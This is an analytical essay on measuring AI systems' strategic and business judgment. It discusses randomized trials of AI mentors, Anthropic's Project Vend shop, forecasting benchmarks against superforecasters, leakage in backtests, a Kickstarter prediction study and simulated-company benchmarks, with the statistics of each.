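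The team measured revenue and profit in four surveys over the next two months. On average, the mentor made no detectable difference. The estimated gain was 0.05 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16), and it dropped to about zero when the team trimmed extreme results more heavily.

The average combined different effects on stronger and weaker businesses, which the team had planned in advance to compare. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing better than the median gained about 15 percent, though the evidence for this gain was weak. Those below the median did 8 to 10 percent worse than similar entrepreneurs who had only the guide. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant.

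The team's explanation of the split has changed. In 2024, the team wrote that weaker entrepreneurs had asked for help with harder problems. In a later version, Otis and colleagues found that the two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but had differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) attributes the split to struggling owners lacking the judgment to discard generic or misleading advice. Random assignment showed that access to the mentor affected the two groups differently, but it could not show why, because nobody had randomly assigned the questions or the way owners used the answers.

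More recent trials have found larger gains, but they test something slightly different. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a trial with 515 fast-growing start-ups in a three-month online accelerator, a programme that coaches young firms. The treated firms learned how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. Compared with the control firms, they found 44 percent more uses for AI, were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so the average depends heavily on a few companies, as it did in the founder trials. The advice was about using AI and didn't come from an AI, though the treated firms used AI more in both strategy and product development.

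Retailers can run much larger trials. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes experiments covering millions of users and products on an online shopping platform. They measured short-term sales, which can be counted easily and quickly.

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, tested whether the design of an AI assistant changes the strategies that managers write. In December 2024 they asked 976 managers, recruited through an online panel, to plan a profitable technology start-up that would halve restaurants' food waste within five years. Each manager wrote a plan alone and then revised it. A third had no help with the revision, and a third could chat with GPT-4o. The rest used Aristotle, a system that also ran on GPT-4o but passed each question either to an assistant that proposed theories or to one that coached the manager. Both chat windows were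 labelled "Aristotle", so managers couldn't tell which version they had.

Two experts rated all the plans without knowing who had used AI. The table shows how much more each group's figures rose from the first plan to the revision, compared with those of managers working alone.

| Change compared with managers working alone | GPT-4o chat | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' rating of the plan, from 1 to 5 | +0.26 | −0.03 |
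| Experts' estimate of the chance of success, in points | +6.2 | −0.9 |
| Managers' own estimate of the chance of success, in points | +1.7 | +3.3 |

The two negative figures are too small to distinguish from zero. Aristotle therefore made managers more optimistic about their plans, but experts did not rate the plans any better. This pattern was strongest among managers with doctorates, whose own estimates rose by 8.4 points with Aristotle. Of these managers, 64 percent asked it only one question.

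Among the 184 managers with at least ten years of managerial experience, Aristotle did raise the experts' ratings, by 0.42. Camuffo and colleagues say that these managers improved without becoming overconfident. But the managers' confidence in their own plans rose more than any other group's in the published results, and that rise was statistically clearer than the rise in quality. The subgroup is also small and one of several the team examined, so the result needs repeating. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might change the comparison between the two designs.

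This experiment randomised the advice but measured experts' opinions of plans. It did not lead any restaurant to waste less food, and nobody knows whether the plans the experts preferred would have earned more. The trial in Kenya measured what businesses earned, but for only two months.

### A shop with no control group

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried the opposite approach. In Project Vend, which it described in a June 2025 report, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, helped set it up. The shop was little more than a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payments, but it handled real money. The model chose what to stock, set prices, dealt with customers over the office messaging system and asked people to do the physical work.

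It ran the shop badly. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and let staff talk it into giving them discount codes. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs about $15 online, it didn't accept.

These were clearly mistakes, even without a control group. Buying something for $15 and selling it for $100 is a good idea whatever else happens that month. A single case can therefore be strong evidence of incompetence, at least when the errors are this plain, but it is much weaker evidence of competence. If the shop had made a profit, it would still have been unclear whether a human shopkeeper could have made more from the same well-paid customers in the same building.

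In a second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic gave the shop newer models and better tools, added another AI agent as chief executive, and opened shops in other cities. The business did much better and mostly stopped having loss-making weeks. But Anthropic made these changes together, and the customers may have lost interest in tricking the shopkeeper, so the improvement can't be credited to any one cause.

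A randomized trial would be feasible here. A company with a hundred offices could toss a coin to decide whether each shop got an AI or a human manager, then compare profits after six months. That would test stocking and pricing, which are quite different from long-range strategy.

### When one firm's advice changes another's results

Suppose an adviser helps a town's bakeries cut waste and lure customers from bakeries without the adviser. If half the bakeries get the advice, each of them gains 2 a month from less waste and 5 from new customers, while each of the others loses 5. A trial comparing the two groups would therefore show a benefit of 12 a month. If every bakery had the adviser, each would gain only 2, because there would be no bakeries without it to take customers from.

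In general, if the real improvement is worth b, the diverted custom is worth d, and a share p of the firms have the adviser, then

advised firm's gain = b + d(1 − p)

unadvised firm's loss = dp

and the trial measures the difference, b + d, whatever the value of p. This is the right figure for a client deciding whether to sign up, because it compares what she would earn with the adviser and without it. It is the wrong figure for a government that wants to know what would happen if everyone signed up. And the client's own profit still shrinks as the adviser spreads, since b + d(1 − p) falls towards b.

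A trial can also understate the benefit of advice if advised founders tell their friends what they have learned and the control group improves. Camuffo and colleagues guarded against this by teaching the two groups at different times and putting founders who already knew each other in the same group. In India, few practices spread between firms, but many spread from a firm's treated plants to its other plants. A trial that used those other plants as its control group would have missed much of the effect.

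Some trials leave out the businesses that lose customers when others succeed. The 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs were scattered across the country and probably seldom competed with each other. If a successful restaurant took its new customers from the one next door, the restaurant that lost them wasn't in the survey.

The usual remedy is to randomise whole markets, so that every bakery in one town gets the adviser and no bakery in another does. This works for bakeries, but it requires more firms because the results of firms in the same town tend to rise and fall together. With 20 bakeries in each town and a correlation of 0.05 between their results, the trial needs about twice as many bakeries as one that randomises them individually. The remedy can't work for aircraft makers, because they all sell to a single world market and there is no other market to serve as a control.

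Researchers can't run such experiments on alliances or wars for the same reason, and no government would choose at random whether to join one. Researchers could give an AI adviser to a random half of the officers on a staff course and have judges compare the two groups' plans. Like the food-waste experiment, that would measure what the judges thought of the plans.

### How many firms a trial would need

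The number of firms a trial needs depends on how large the gain is compared with the ordinary variation in firms' results. If 5 percent of worthless advisers and 80 percent of good ones are to pass, as in the earlier calculation of decisions, a trial needs about 25/d² firms in total, where d is now the gain divided by the standard deviation of the results.

| Gain, in standard deviations | Firms needed | Comparable result |
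|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | Typical gain from AI in early studies of writing and customer support, according to Otis and colleagues |
| 0.19 | 680 | Estimated gain for the stronger Kenyan entrepreneurs |
| 0.084 | 3,500 | Estimated revenue gain in the founder trials |
| 0.021 | 56,000 | An edge a quarter as large as in the founder trials |

Good measurement reduces these numbers. A plain comparison of 640 firms would have a standard error of 0.079 standard deviations, but the confidence interval for the trial in Kenya implies one of about 0.056. The team surveyed the firms three times beforehand and four times afterwards, which improved precision about as much as doubling the number of firms would have. This gain depends on past results predicting later ones well, and last month's profit is a good predictor of next month's but a much weaker predictor of profit in ten years.

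An experiment with a few thousand firms could therefore be enough to certify an AI system's advice on decisions such as stock control, pricing, or whether to drop a weak product. Many firms face these decisions, the results show up in the accounts within a year or two, and much of the benefit doesn't depend on rivals lacking the same advice. Certification would mean that clients do better on average than similar firms with ordinary help. The Kenyan results are a reason to check weaker firms separately.

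To test a claim of superhuman skill, researchers would have to give the control group advice from the best human strategists. If the AI system's advantage over them were a quarter as large as the gain in the founder trials, a trial would need 56,000 firms, half of them in the control group. At the $250,000 per firm that the consultants in India would have charged, advising the control group alone would cost $7 billion, and there probably aren't enough leading strategists to advise 28,000 firms.

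The wait would be a problem even if someone paid for the trial. A trial of advice about entering foreign markets would need thousands of firms considering such a move, and the results would take about ten years. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and had long since replaced it by the time *Management Science* published the Kenyan trial in 2026. The results of a ten-year trial would be about a system that nobody still used, and they would apply to a later system only if it gave similar advice.

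## Forecasting scores as a measure of strategic judgment

A trial of advice about foreign markets would take ten years, but a forecast made in March that a country will raise its tariffs by December can be scored in December. Strategists make many such forecasts on the way to a recommendation, and outsiders can check these more quickly than any other part of their work. By late 2026, AI systems were making such forecasts about as well as top human forecasters, at least on questions that resolve within weeks or months. It is less clear whether good forecasters also give good strategic advice.

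### Scoring a forecast

Nobody sees the result of an option that a firm rejects. But a forecast of an outside event, such as a tariff increase, can be scored even if nobody acted on it, because the forecast doesn't affect the event. One event therefore provides a result for every forecaster who answered the question, and a tournament can put hundreds of questions to all its entrants.

To be scored, a forecast must state a numerical probability for a question that will have a clear answer by a fixed date. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Forecasters who avoid numbers and dates can also say afterwards that the event almost happened, or that it still will.

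The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance of the tariff increase is 70 percent. A forecaster who says 70 percent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the tariff goes up and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't, which averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who exaggerates and says 90 percent scores 0.01 or 0.81, which averages 0.25. A forecaster who knows nothing and says 50 percent also averages 0.25.

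In general, if the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only when q equals p. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best average score by stating what they really believe.

A forecaster who correctly says 70 percent on questions like this one scores 0.04 better on average than someone who always says 50. Detecting that gap by the same standards as before takes about 130 questions with independent outcomes. That is close to the 150 decisions needed to recognise an adviser who is right 60 percent of the time, but forecasters in a tournament can answer 130 questions in a few months. Tournaments also compare forecasters with one another, which avoids the problem that a charlatan can pass many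 tests designed for a single forecaster.

### The human record

Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, published in 2005, was the first large test of political forecasting. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as the risk of war between states and growth in emerging markets. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. But they took part anonymously and were not competing, so the study measured typical performance rather than the best that people can do.

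In 2011, the US intelligence community began sponsoring a tournament in which five research programmes competed to give the most accurate probabilities on more than 200 questions, from oil prices to clashes between China and Japan. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, won. Its best method scored 60 percent better than the simple average of forecasts from untrained people working alone, and 40 percent better than the other programmes.

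Each year the project moved its top 2 percent of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Tetlock and colleagues found that they did not slip back towards the average, although some of the experts the project consulted had expected them to, as lucky guessers would. The project had picked these people on one year's questions and scored them on the next year's, which removes the selection effect. Their new teammates may have helped, because the project also found that people forecast better in teams.

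Accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens, but more slowly for better forecasters. A 2015 study led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead (reported in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026), but even 300 days is a short time in strategy.

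Forecasting records that span many years are rare because someone has to write down the probabilities and then wait. In 2023 Tetlock and several colleagues published an analysis of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions covered things that change slowly, such as national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. Specialists beat non-specialists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster. Some expertise can therefore last for decades, at least on questions where the safest guess is that little will change, but strategic advice matters most when something is about to change.

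### AI forecasters in 2026

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that, as of mid-2025, the leading language models appeared to beat the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus but still did significantly worse than forecasters with a strong record there.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that the best model in their sample, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. If the superforecasters' probabilities had been exactly right, this gap of 0.02 would mean that the model's were typically off by about 14 percentage points, the square root of 0.02. In 2026 the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap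 on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017 and projected that it would close in November.

The gap seems to have closed sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, combines several language models with a news search. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one 41 percent of the time. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets, which often require judgment about one-off events.

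The comparison is indirect because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the newest models answered none of the same questions as the first group of superforecasters. Raw Brier scores on different questions are not comparable, because the luck term p(1 − p) is 0.21 for an event with a 70 percent chance and 0.01 for one with a 99 percent chance. The institute adjusts for difficulty but acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

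*Not So Fast* (2026) was published by Good Judgment, which has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but some of its objections are sound. It says that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams and update their answers together. It also reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts on market questions correlated at 0.994 with the market prices that ForecastBench had shown it. A system that copies the price will score about as well as the market without making any judgment.

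Beating the market price would be better evidence of judgment. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post, applied this standard to the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had been given. None beat it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. This evidence therefore doesn't show that the superforecasters know more than the market either.

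Metaculus compares human and AI forecasters more directly by giving the same questions to a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, and a team of the best AI systems, called bots. The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the Pros gave it. A score of −20 means the bots' probability was about 18 percent lower than the Pros'. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December, gives the scores so far.

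| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, so luck alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. The implied standard error is about 3 points, so the true difference could plausibly be as much as 6 points in either direction. The bots have clearly caught up a great deal. But four of the ten Pros finished above every individual bot, so it is hard to argue from this tournament that any one system is better than the best humans.

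AI systems did better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. In September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Winning a single season depends partly on luck, so three places in the top five are stronger evidence than the win. A year earlier, De Neufville had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now thinks they are close, though he also works with an AI forecasting company.

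These tournaments mostly measure short-range forecasts. ForecastBench ranks a new system after 50 days, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest horizons. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI systems' ten-year forecasts. Evaluators can already check whether a system's long-range probabilities contradict one another, but consistent probabilities can still be wrong.

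Hundreds of questions can also share a single source of error. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. If many questions depend on how fast AI improves, they count as only a few independent tests, like the results of firms in the same recession.

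### Tests on past events

Developers would like to avoid waiting for outcomes by asking a system to forecast past events, a method called backtesting. This works only if the system has no access to what happened next. In 2025, Daniel Paleka and colleagues catalogued many ways the answers leak into such tests.

A model tested on a past event may have read about it during training, since a model's knowledge often has no sharp cutoff date. Its search tool may return a page that has an old date but has since been edited. The question can also give the answer away. If a test written in 2026 uses only questions with known answers and includes "Will this country leave the alliance before 2040?", the answer must be yes, because nobody could know before 2040 that it was no.

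*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses by Metaculus and about 80 other sources, questions claims of parity with human forecasters that rest on backtests. Phan and colleagues, for example, reported a Brier score of 0.0934 for their system on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. The system's lead depended on a statistical adjustment that they didn't apply to the crowd, and it did not reappear on another set of questions. A later system, AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 against 0.111 for superforecasters, but its developers found leaked information in 1.65 percent of its search results. If a leak moves a forecast from 50 percent to a correct 100 percent, the score on that question improves by 0.25, so such leaks on about one question in eighty would account for the whole 0.003 lead.

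Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, a paper cited in the Metaculus review, found a 52 percent gap in Brier scores when models were only asked to pretend they didn't know. The ideal experiment for long-range forecasts would be to train a model only on text from before a certain date, keeping out every trace of the later period, and then ask it about the decades that followed.

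### The Kickstarter tournament

Most forecasting tournaments ask about public events. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) uses a task closer to business strategy, predicting which new products would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to help bring proposed products to market.

They chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money, had funding goals of at least $10,000, and had launched after every model's training data ended. GPT-5 turned each project's page into an anonymous summary of about 500 words that left out the product's name and the amount raised so far. The team collected all the predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025 and deposited them in a public archive before the outcomes were known, so neither people nor models could have looked up the answers.

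The team showed 19 language models all 435 possible pairs of the 30 projects and asked which project in each pair would raise more. Each model saw every pair in both orders, making 870 comparisons. A project's rank depended on how many of its 58 comparisons it won. The team also recruited 368 managers through an online panel, gave each of them three pairs, and excluded those who failed attention checks or appeared to have used AI. The remaining 346 covered all 870 comparisons, but with only slightly more than one judgment for each, so combining their answers could do little to average out individual mistakes. Three investors with MBA training, all current students or recent graduates, ranked the 30 projects on paper while on camera.

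The main measure was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of funds raised, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average for random ordering.

| | Rank correlation with funds raised | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five projects' money captured by own top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
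| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

Most versions of GPT-5 had correlations between 0.67 and 0.71, so the result isn't due to one model scoring well by chance. Combining the best model's ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, which was lower than the model's alone.

Thirty projects leave a lot of uncertainty around 0.74. The standard method converts a correlation r into

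z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n projects. For r = 0.74, z is 0.95 and the standard error is 0.19. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95 percent interval from about 0.52 to 0.87. The same calculation for the best investor gives 0.11 to 0.70, so the two intervals overlap. Csaszar and colleagues compared the two on the same projects, which is a sharper test, and got a p-value of 0.063, just short of the usual 5 percent threshold. The model's lead over the managers was much clearer, with a p-value of 0.001. To narrow the interval around 0.74 to 0.05 either way would take about 300 projects.

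This interval also does not account for 0.74 being the highest of 19 scores, so the model was probably somewhat lucky. A second test on 26 other projects gave slightly lower correlations. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were again among the strongest models, but this test included no people, so the comparison with humans is based only on the original 30 projects.

The managers' result depends heavily on the choice of measure. They ranked the projects much less accurately than the best investor did, but the projects they would have picked raised far more money. One project raised $481,926, more than a third of the total for all 30, so picking it can make up for many mistakes about the rest.

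The tournament met one condition for a test of superhuman skill, because people and models had the same information. It did not include the best human strategists, and Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows who they are. The investors may also have lost an advantage by working from short summaries, since investors often rely on meeting the founders. The horizon was short because Kickstarter projects stay open for several weeks and the team chose those closest to their end dates. The money a product raises on Kickstarter does not show whether the company delivered it, let alone whether the company still existed ten years later.

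### From forecasting to advising

Companies and governments already use AI forecasts to make decisions. According to the Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), the British firm Mantic supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its sector and has worked for the British government.

Csaszar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bloom and others, which found that firms with better foresight had higher productivity and performance. This is a correlation, and it has the same weakness as the accounts of chief executives. Good records may make a well-run firm both more accurate in its forecasts and more profitable. If so, buying better forecasts would not make a badly run firm profitable.

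A more basic problem is that advice depends on an interventional forecast, which predicts what will happen if someone deliberately takes a stated action. Most of the forecasts that people can score predict what will happen anyway. Conditional prediction markets come closer, because traders bet on an outcome, such as a firm's profit, on the condition that the firm adopts a certain plan, and they get their money back if it doesn't. A second market covers the case where the firm does not adopt the plan. However, the difference between the two prices may not equal the effect of the plan.

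Suppose a firm is considering a cost-cutting programme that would add $5 million to its profit whatever happens. Its board will see the latest sales figures before it decides and is much more likely to adopt the programme if sales are falling.

| | Sales healthy (half the time) | Sales falling (half the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit without the programme | 50 | 10 |
| Profit with the programme | 55 | 15 |
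| Chance that the board adopts it | 10% | 90% |

Traders who know all of this will expect a profit of 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 55 = 19 if the board adopts the programme and 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 46 if it doesn't. Both prices are accurate forecasts, because adoption is a sign that sales are falling. But a board that read the gap of −27 as the programme's effect would reject a programme that always helps. In Holland's formula from the first section, the gap is the true effect of 5 plus −32, the difference that would have existed without any programme.

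The prices would be right if a coin toss decided whether the firm adopted the programme. Adoption would then not be evidence about anything else that affects sales, so traders would expect 35 with the programme and 30 without it. The firm could toss the coin in only one case out of twenty and cancel the bets in the other nineteen, as long as traders didn't know in advance which case they were in. But a board is unlikely to accept even a one-in-twenty chance that a coin would decide whether to merge with a rival.

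A forecaster can instead take the other causes into account explicitly. Given that sales are falling, the forecasts are 15 with the programme and 10 without it, and the difference is the correct 5. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI systems are well suited to this, because ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations to forecast, far too many to ask of people. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. If the board also reacts to something the forecaster hasn't thought of, such as a rumour about a supplier, the forecasts will again be wrong about the programme's effect. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now using a strategy game to measure how well they forecast the effects of actions.

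Forecasting scores would be an imperfect measure of advice even if forecasters understood causes perfectly. For the appliance firm, entering is worth 80 million more than staying out if demand grows and 70 million less in a price war, so it should enter if the chance of growth is above 70/150, or about 47 percent. The true chance is 70 percent. One forecaster says 95 percent and another says 45. Each is off by 25 points, so they have the same expected Brier score, but the first would advise the firm to enter and the second would advise it to stay out, which costs 35 million on average. A third forecaster who says 50 percent has a better expected score than the first but gives the same advice. A forecast error costs the firm money only if it changes the decision, which the Brier score does not take into account.

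Scoreable questions also tend to be small. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench's market questions include whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, and says that its clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. An analyst can break a large question into smaller ones, which for the appliance firm might be whether the tariff will rise, whether a competitor will build a warehouse and whether the currency will fall. Forecasts on these can be scored, but the judgment about how much each should count in the decision can't be, and neither can the idea of licensing the product to a local firm, which might be better than entering or staying out.

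Advice can change the outcome that the adviser predicted. Suppose an adviser warns that there is a 60 percent chance of a strike, and the firm raises wages to prevent it. If there is no strike, the adviser's Brier score is 0.36, while a rival who said 5 percent gets a better score of 0.0025. The adviser could instead forecast the chance of a strike if wages stay the same, but that forecast can't be scored once the firm raises them. A prediction can also make itself come true. If a widely used AI system predicts that a healthy supplier will fail, its clients may cause the failure by taking their orders elsewhere, and the system would then get an excellent score.

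Scoring advisers on forecasts about their own recommendations would also reward them for recommending whatever is easiest to predict. If the appliance firm stays out, its profit will be either 20 million or 10 million, so an adviser who recommends staying out can forecast a profit above zero with certainty and get a perfect score of 0. An honest adviser who recommends entry has to put the chance of a profit above zero at 70 percent and expects to score 0.21, even though entry is the better choice.

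## Simulated companies and strategy games

In a computer simulation, an evaluator can see what the rejected option would have led to. If the appliance firm and its market were a program, the evaluator could save the program's state on the day of the decision, let the firm enter in one copy and stay out in another, and compare the results ten simulated years later. A number called a seed determines the program's random events, so the evaluator could repeat the same luck by reusing a seed or get different luck by changing it. Running both copies with a few hundred seeds would fill in all four cells of the table in the first section.

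Testing two plans with the same luck also takes much less computing. Suppose one plan for entering a market earns 100 million if demand grows and loses 60 million in a price war, while another earns 110 million or loses 52 million in the same situations. The second plan is better in both, by 9.4 million on average. If each plan had its own luck, an evaluator would need about 760 runs of each to detect that difference by the standards used earlier, because luck moves the results by about 160 million. If both plans face the same seeds, a handful of runs is enough.

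*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online shop in which the evaluator can save the market together with everything the AI system has seen and written, then restart from that moment with a different action or a different model. The AI system can therefore try a second option without remembering how the first turned out, which a human strategist can't do.

### A battery company with no luck

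In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested AI systems on Back Bay Battery, a business school teaching simulation. The player runs a battery maker for eight years. At the start, an established type of battery brings in about 80 percent of revenue, and a newer type, the supercapacitor, brings in the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a small research budget.

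Around the fourth year, cheap foreign competition cuts sales of the old battery. Supercapacitors pay off only after several years of concentrated research, so a player who ignores them ends up with a shrinking company, and one who moves too early runs out of money. Players lose their jobs if they miss their sales forecasts badly or lose money three years in a row.

Allen and McDonald tested 34 language models and compared them with the first attempts of 249 MBA students, made between 2018 and 2025. Their score gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from supercapacitors, each rescaled so that the best run gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

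Models from 2022 and 2023 did much worse than the students. Several from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the students' average, with OpenAI's o3-mini in first place. But the leading models of mid-to-late 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below that average. They made good profits from the old battery, invested too little in the new one, and often got fired early. Switching off the firing rule left the pattern much the same.

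The choice of score explains part of this decline. The default instructions did not specify whether the models should aim for profit, revenue or growth, and a model that concentrates on profit does well on only a third of the score. Allen and McDonald also tried instructions that stressed the new technology. GPT-5 improved slightly, but o3-mini spent so heavily on supercapacitors that it was fired much earlier. Testing only one version of the instructions would have given a misleading picture of at least one of the two models.

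Some models had probably been trained on material about the exercise. When Allen and McDonald asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed answers that matched published teaching materials. The team therefore renamed the company, its products and its customers, and rewrote the briefing. None of the six could give useful advice about a simulation with the new name. This check gave the models only a name, so it doesn't rule out that they recognized the exercise during the test itself, when they also saw the figures and the choice between an old and a new technology.

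Back Bay Battery has no random events, so the same decisions always produce the same results. The scores therefore show how models handle one scenario, and a model that does well may only suit that scenario. The comparison with people is also rough. The students were taking a course on innovation that probably led them to expect a disruptive technology, but they spent only an hour or two on the exercise. They were well trained but were not the best human strategists.

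### Simulated markets with luck

Newer simulations include random events and have tested more recent models.

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an AI system in charge of a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The AI sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients. It has to use sales records and simulated social media to estimate how satisfied customers are and how much they would pay. The score is the cash left on the last day. Of 16 models, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished any run with more than the initial $1 million, and four others went bankrupt in every run.

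In Business Arena, the AI system runs a shop that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses in other countries. Product details, supplier prices and delivery times come from real listings on Alibaba.com, and 60 scripted sellers compete for the same buyers. The shop starts with $80,000. Average final net worth ranged from $20,856 for the weakest of 15 models to $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 51 percent of all runs lost money.

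In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) had eight companies compete in one market for 500 days, with AI systems running most or all of them. Only GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 Max made money on average.

| Test | Models | Random events | Runs per model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back Bay Battery | 34 | None | Several | Profit, revenue and sales of the new technology |
| CEO-Bench | 16 | One seed | 3 | Cash at the end of the best run |
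| Business Arena | 15 | One seed | 10 | Average net worth at the end |
| CEO Arena | 8 | Three seeds | 24 | Average gain in cash and stock |

The newest models did best in CEO-Bench and CEO Arena, so the decline that Allen and McDonald found in 2025 doesn't seem to be general. Those tests differ too much from Back Bay Battery to show whether the same models would now do well at it.

### What one seed does to a ranking

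Running a model several times on one seed shows how much its own choices vary from run to run, but not how it would do in a market with different luck.

CEO-Bench ranks each model by the best of three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with $11.3 million, but its other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. If its true chance of surviving a run is one in three, all three runs would fail about 30 percent of the time, and it would then rank about thirteenth of 16. Ranking by the best run also rewards risk-taking, as happens when forecasters become famous for predicting a crash.

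Pan and colleagues ran each model ten times and measured how reliable the scores were, meaning what share of the variation came from lasting differences between models. A single run had a reliability of 0.626. The reliability of an average of k runs is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one run. For ten runs this comes to 0.944. When they split the ten runs at random into two sets of five, the same three models led in both sets 98.7 percent of the time.

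Ten runs are still too few to say which of the three is best. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged $188,488 and GPT-5.6 Sol $168,867, but one run of either model typically differs from its average by about $50,000 or more. Detecting the gap of about $20,000 between their averages would take about 107 runs of each.

The figure of 0.944 also applies only to this one simulated market, which may happen to suit some models, perhaps because it has a tariff shock and they check tariffs often. Suppose that 50 percent of the variation in scores comes from general skill, 15 percent from how well a model suits this market and 35 percent from differences between its runs. Averaging ten runs on one seed reduces the 35 to 3.5 but does not change the 15. An evaluator would then calculate a reliability of 65/68.5, or 0.95, because scores from one seed can't separate skill from suitability. General skill would account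 for only 50/68.5, or 0.73, of the variation in average scores. Averaging ten runs on ten different seeds would also reduce the 15 to 1.5, which raises general skill's share to 0.91 with the same amount of computing.

Running more seeds is affordable. Claude Fable 5's best run in CEO-Bench cost $265, so a hundred seeds would cost about $27,000 at that rate. By comparison, the trial of superhuman advice described earlier would have cost $7 billion for the control group alone.

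The software around a model also affects the results. Chen and colleagues gave most models a simple set of tools and cleared their working memory each simulated week, except for a file of the model's own notes. When they ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through their developers' own coding products instead, both models took fewer actions a day and earned less. A certificate would therefore have to cover the model together with its software, and a developer who changed either would need a new test.

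### Simple programs that beat the models

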